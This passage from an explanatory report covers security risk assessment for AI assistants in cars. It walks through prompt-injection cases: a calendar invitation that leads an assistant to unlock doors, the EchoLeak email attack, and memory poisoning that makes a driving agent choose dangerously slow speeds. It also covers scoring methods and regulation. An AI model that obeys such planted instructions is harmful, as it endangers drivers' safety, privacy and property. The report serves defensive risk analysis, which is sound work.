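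The usual feasibility factors also measure the attacker's effort but not how often the attack succeeds. If an invitation misleads the assistant in one car out of 200, it is a poor way to break into a particular car, but an attacker who sends it to 100,000 drivers would unlock about 500 cars. Nassi and colleagues note that each further victim takes almost no extra effort. A TARA that covers one car at a time can easily miss this.

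An assistant with 10 sources of outside text and 20 tools has 200 possible paths from a source to a tool, not counting paths that go through stored memory or another agent.

A carmaker can avoid some of these difficulties by assuming that an attacker already controls the model's output. It then works out what each tool call could do and which checks would stop it. Those checks are ordinary software, which a TARA handles well. This approach overstates the risk from attacks that the model usually resists, and it doesn't cover false advice.

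### AgentHeLLM: harms to people and paths to them

Stappen and colleagues adapted TARA for assistants in a method called AgentHeLLM. It treats people's interests as the assets to protect, whereas a conventional analysis might list the memory or the microphone.

They argue that existing lists of AI threats mix up what an attacker does with what the victim loses. Of the ten threat categories they examined from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, seven described methods of attack, two described consequences, and one combined them. "Memory poisoning", for example, is a method that an attacker could use to track the driver, frighten them or bias the assistant's recommendations. A team that works through a list of methods might consider only one of these harms.

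AgentHeLLM has seven kinds of asset, based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The examples come from the researchers, who did not carry out the attacks in a car.

| Asset | Example of harm |
|---|---|
| Life and bodily health | The assistant keeps asking the driver questions on a motorway |
| Mental and emotional well-being | The assistant gives a false warning of engine failure |
| Privacy and personal data | A planted rule sends the car's position to the attacker when the temperature passes 25°C |
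| Knowledge, thought and belief | Tampered documents lead the assistant to recommend unsafe routes |
| Material and economic resources | A planted rule runs the heating or air conditioning at full power and drains the battery |
| Reputation and dignity | The assistant announces a psychiatrist's appointment in front of colleagues |
| Social relationships and trust | The assistant asks the driver's family for $10,000 in the driver's name |

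The list covers the driver and passengers. The method also considers other road users, the companies that make the car and its services, and people the attacker can reach through the driver's accounts.

To find attack paths, the team draws a diagram of actors, such as people and agents, and data sources, such as a calendar or the assistant's memory. An actor can read from a data source, write to one, start a conversation with another actor, or reply in an existing conversation.

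An attack then needs two kinds of path. A **poison path** carries the harmful content to the victim, and a **trigger path** causes it to be read. In the unlocking example, the poison path begins when the attacker puts the invitation in the calendar, and the trigger is the driver's question about today's meetings. EchoLeak, a real flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, worked the same way. A malicious email did nothing until the user asked an ordinary question that made Copilot retrieve it.

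Sometimes the attacker has to create the trigger too. They might text the driver to ask about tomorrow's meeting, hoping that the driver will pass the question to the assistant. The trigger path is then a small attack of its own, with its own steps. AgentHeLLM adds up the effort for each step:

cost of step = cost of sending the content + cost of opening a channel + cost of getting it read

The last two costs apply only when the attack requires them. For example, the last one is zero if the assistant checks new messages automatically. The researchers released a free tool that searches a diagram for the lowest-cost attacks.

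The method is better at finding attacks than at rating them. It treats every connection as equally easy to exploit, although some models resist prompt injection far better than others. It also assumes a fixed set of agents, so it would miss any agent the assistant discovers during a journey. It has not yet been tested on production systems.

### When a slow car passes the safety check

A TARA for an assistant becomes more complicated if the assistant can influence how the car drives. Eslami and Yu (2025), in *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles*, analysed a proposed design with three parts:

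- The **personal agent** talks with the driver, remembers preferences and works out what the driver wants, such as a quick journey. It is a kind of assistant.
- The **driving-strategy agent** combines that goal with information about traffic and proposes a target speed, a route or a lane change. It is a kind of driving model.
- The **safety check** applies fixed rules about collisions, acceleration and traffic law. It can approve a proposal, send it back or substitute a more cautious one.

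Neither agent can operate the steering or brakes directly. This is a sensible division, but Eslami and Yu describe several chains of events that get past it. One begins with the personal agent's memory:

1. An attacker plants a false note that the car has a minor fault and should stay below about 45 km/h.
2. The personal agent treats the note as genuine and passes on a preference for slow driving.
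3. The driving-strategy agent proposes a lower speed.
4. The safety check approves it, because the speed is within the physical limits.

The researchers tried this with the language model Llama 3.1 in eight written driving scenarios, some of them urgent. Target speeds fell from 80–90 km/h to 30–60 km/h. In a related test, false information from roadside equipment reduced one target speed from about 90 km/h to 36 km/h and another, on a residential road, from 45 km/h to 9 km/h. Neither test used a car, and eight scenarios are too few to show how often the attack would work.

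They do show a gap in the rules, because the check could detect a car going too fast for the road but not one going dangerously slowly. A car doing 40 km/h among others doing 90 may well cause a crash, so that speed is arguably unsafe. The carmaker could add a rule that compares the target speed with that of the surrounding traffic. It could also accept fault reports only from the car's own diagnostics, as with the battery warnings discussed earlier.

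Eslami and Yu also scored 15 threats for six types of car. They rated each threat from 1 to 4 for its effect on safety, how hard it is to detect, how long it lasts and how far it distorts the system's goals, then added the ratings. Memory poisoning scored 4 out of 16 in a manually driven car with simple agents, and 15 in an autonomous car with highly capable ones. The scores are their own judgements and leave out how likely an attack is.

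### A score for prompt injection

Nassi and colleagues included likelihood in their scoring method, which they adapted from ISO/SAE 21434 for users of Google's Gemini. They give an attack 0 to 3 points for each of six factors, with more points for an easier attack.

| Factor | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Laptop or phone | Server or special radio | Cluster of graphics processors | Restricted tools, such as advanced spyware |
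| Expertise | Basic computer skills | Computing degree | AI doctorate | Group of experts |
| Opportunity | Any time | Often | About once a month | About once a year |
| Knowledge | Public information | Victim's email address | Victim's password | How the assistant works internally |
| Preparation | Under a day | Under a week | Under a month | Under a year |
| Victim's involvement | None | Routine request | Unusual request | Extensive help |

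The likelihood is the average:

*L* = (equipment + expertise + opportunity + knowledge + preparation + involvement) / 6

An attack is very unlikely if *L* is below 0.6, unlikely from 0.6, moderately likely from 1.2, likely from 1.8 and very likely from 2.4.

For impact, the researchers rate the financial, operational, safety and privacy harm separately and use the highest rating. A financial loss under $100 is minor, for example, and one over $10,000 is critical. A matrix then gives the risk:

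| | Negligible | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Low | Medium | High | Very High | Critical |
| Likely | Low | Medium | High | High | Very High |
| Moderately likely | Very Low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely | Very Low | Very Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Very unlikely | Very Low | Very Low | Very Low | Low | Low |

Nassi and colleagues reported that 73% of the threats to Gemini users rated High to Critical, but their list has 10 such threats out of 14, or 71%. They may have counted the video-streaming attack twice, because they ran it through both an invitation and an email. That would make 11 out of 15, or 73%.

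They then estimated the risk with their proposed defences in place. Six threats fell to Medium, four to Low and four to Very Low. These ratings are sensitive to small changes in scoring. The six factors scored 1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2, an average of 1.17, which is just under the 1.2 threshold for a moderately likely attack. One more point for any factor would turn all six Medium ratings into High. The calendar attack of January 2026 would justify an extra point for expertise, because it was written in ordinary language.

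The impact ratings also involve judgement. The researchers rated the disinformation attack's impact as minor in their discussion but negligible in their table. For a very likely attack, using the lower rating reduces the overall risk from Medium to Low.

#### The unlocking attack, scored

The scores below are invented for the example of the calendar invitation. "Content defences" are measures such as the classifiers described earlier.

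| Factor | No defences | Content defences |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | 3 |
| Expertise | 3 | 1 |
| Opportunity | 3 | 1 |
| Knowledge | 2 | 2 |
| Preparation | 3 | 2 |
| Victim's involvement | 2 | 0 |
| **Average** | **2.67, very likely** | **1.5, moderately likely** |

The impact is severe because a thief could get into the car. Nassi and colleagues rated the safety impact of opening a window at home as severe for the same reason. The risk is therefore Very High without defences. The content defences make the attack much harder but only lower the risk to High.

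The carmaker then adds an enforcement layer that blocks the assistant from unlocking the doors while a stranger's text is in the conversation. If the worst remaining result is that the assistant reads out an advertisement, the impact is minor and the risk is Low. The enforcement layer alone would have reduced the risk to Medium, so in this example it reduces the risk more than the content defences do.

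The result depends on what else the attacker can reach. Nassi and colleagues rated switching on a boiler as moderate. If a hidden instruction can still turn on the cabin heating, giving that a similar rating would leave the risk at Medium.

An average can also hide an important obstacle to an attack. An attack that scores 3 on five factors and 0 on the victim's involvement averages 2.5, which counts as very likely even though the victim has to give extensive help. A carmaker that uses this method should look at the individual scores as well, and replace guesses with measured success rates where it has them.

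### What the vehicle rules require

Carmakers also have to satisfy regulators, and a good risk score is not enough. The table covers four vehicle rules and one voluntary specification. As first adopted, none set a test specifically for language models.

| Document | Where and when it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | In the EU, new vehicle types since July 2022 and all new cars since July 2024. Some other countries also use it | A system for managing cybersecurity, a risk assessment and tests of the security measures |
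| UN Regulation 156 | The same dates in the EU | A system for managing software updates and protecting them from tampering |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary, published in December 2024 | Safety requirements, data checks, testing and monitoring for AI that affects road safety |
| GB 44495-2024 | China, new vehicle types since January 2026 and types already approved from January 2028 | A system for managing cybersecurity, plus technical requirements and test methods |
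| US connected-vehicle rule | Software from model year 2027 and hardware from model year 2030 | No covered connectivity or automated-driving technology from suppliers with specified links to China or Russia |

UN Regulation 155 comes closest to requiring tests of an assistant. Before an authority approves a vehicle type, the carmaker must assess the vehicle's risks and test whether its security measures work. The carmaker must also monitor cars on the road for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year. Many carmakers use ISO/SAE 21434 to show that they meet these requirements.

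The regulation lists threats for carmakers to consider, including attacks through third-party apps. It dates from 2020, before carmakers began to use large language models in assistants, so prompt injection is not on the original list. But if a carmaker identifies prompt injection as a risk and relies on an enforcement layer to reduce it, the duty to test security measures should cover that layer. The regulation doesn't set a number of prompts to try or an acceptable success rate for attacks, so two carmakers could test their assistants very differently and both get approval.

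UN Regulation 156 requires a carmaker to track software versions, check whether an update affects approved functions and make sure a failed update leaves the car in a safe state. These duties make sense for a model file stored in the car, but they probably don't cover a change to a cloud model, because that change leaves the car's software version the same.

**ISO/PAS 8800** mainly covers accidents caused by AI errors, while deliberate attacks fall largely under ISO/SAE 21434. ISO/PAS 8800 is relevant to a driving model that affects braking or steering, but probably doesn't cover an assistant that only plays music and warms seats.

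China's GB 44495 is more specific than Regulation 155. It sets requirements for remote commands, third-party apps and external connections, and describes how to test them. For example, a tester can check whether the car rejects a forged unlock command. The standard does not require a test in which the car's genuine assistant sends an unlock command after reading a stranger's message.

**The US connected-vehicle rule**, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, concerns who supplied the technology. Carmakers and importers have to declare that they comply, but they don't have to show that an assistant resists attacks. The United States does not approve vehicle types in advance, so it has no equivalent of Regulation 155 to require this either. The rule could still affect which language model a carmaker chooses. It exempts some open-source software, but it is unclear how that exemption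 applies to a Chinese model with downloadable weights, especially after a carmaker has modified it. It may also matter whether the model is part of the connectivity or automated-driving system.

### How the EU AI Act treats cars

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its strictest technical requirements apply to "high-risk" systems and cover areas including risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these requirements. According to the European Parliament, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI used as a safety component in regulated products.

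Most of these requirements will not apply directly to cars. Future of Life Institute's *Annex I* lists the main vehicle-approval regulations in Section B, one of the Act's two groups of existing product laws. Only a few articles of the Act apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, according to the amended text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). These are mainly the rule for classifying a system as high-risk, a new article on tests in real conditions, and changes to other laws.

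According to the European Commission's *Article 109*, one of those changes requires the EU to take the Act's technical requirements "into account" when it writes further rules for AI safety components under its 2019 vehicle-safety regulation. Later vehicle rules could therefore apply those requirements to driving models, possibly in a modified form.

#### Is an assistant a safety component?

According to the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, an AI system in a car is high-risk only if it is a safety component or is itself a regulated product, and only if an outside body must assess the product. Squire Patton Boggs' *AI Act and the Auto Sector* applies this to AI that needs an outside assessment under the vehicle-approval rules.

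The 2026 amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), AI that serves only for user assistance or convenience does not count, even when it is built into a regulated product, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

A driving model that decides when to brake would probably count as a safety component, while an assistant that only finds restaurants would not. An assistant that can switch off the defroster or change the drive mode is harder to classify, because the carmaker may intend it as a convenience but a wrong command at speed could be dangerous. An enforcement layer that blocks such commands would strengthen the argument that the assistant is not a safety component, though this is an inference from the definition and not an official ruling.

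#### Duties that already apply

Assistants that are not high-risk must still follow the Act's transparency rules, which have applied since 2 August 2026. Drivers must be told that they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious.

The Act also comes closer than the vehicle rules to requiring security tests of language models, but it places the duty on the companies that supply them. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, must carry out and document adversarial tests, which look for ways to make a model misbehave. A carmaker's supplier in this category must test its model, but not necessarily with that carmaker's tools, standing instructions and enforcement layer.

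The amendment also lets EU countries choose whether to allow road tests of high-risk AI outside the usual approval process. The developer must agree a test plan with the authorities, and carmakers do not have to take part.

#### Two accounts that need correcting

*Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, from the European transport partnership ERTICO, gives August 2028 as the date high-risk obligations will apply to vehicle safety components. This conflicts with the rule that only certain articles apply to cars under EU type approval. The date applies to products in Section A, such as lifts and toys.

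*On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility* (Conti, Perinello and Salviati, 2026) classifies transport AI in general as high-risk. The paper appeared at a conference in September 2026 but gives the old deadlines of August 2026 and August 2027, and it doesn't discuss the separate treatment of approved vehicles. Its classification does fit AI safety components in road-traffic management, which the Act lists as high-risk in their own right.

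### How much security work the research contains

Conti and colleagues also surveyed how researchers use language models and related AI in transport. They found 125 publications in an academic database and analyzed 35 of them in full. Only two of the 35 implemented any security measures. One protected data integrity, and the other blocked invalid or harmful prompts to a system for dispatching vehicle fleets.

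They then compared the papers with requirements from the AI Act, on a scale from 1 (not mentioned) to 5 (fully assessed and integrated):

| Requirement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Defined measures of accuracy | 3.03 |
| Resistance to errors and attacks | 1.57 |
| Cybersecurity protection | 1.17 |
| Adversarial testing | 1.11 |

These 35 papers evidently focus much more on accuracy than on attacks. But the survey offers little evidence about assistants in cars. Its search terms included "urban mobility", "traffic management" and "smart city", and none referred specifically to cars or voice assistants. Most of the selected papers are about predicting traffic, managing it or forecasting where people will travel. The search would have missed much of the research on car assistants, including AgentHeLLM and CAR-bench.

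A low score also means different things for different systems. A program that forecasts traffic from road sensors may never process a stranger's message, so its developers have less reason to test for prompt injection, but they still need to consider false sensor data. An assistant that reads email and unlocks doors needs testing for both.
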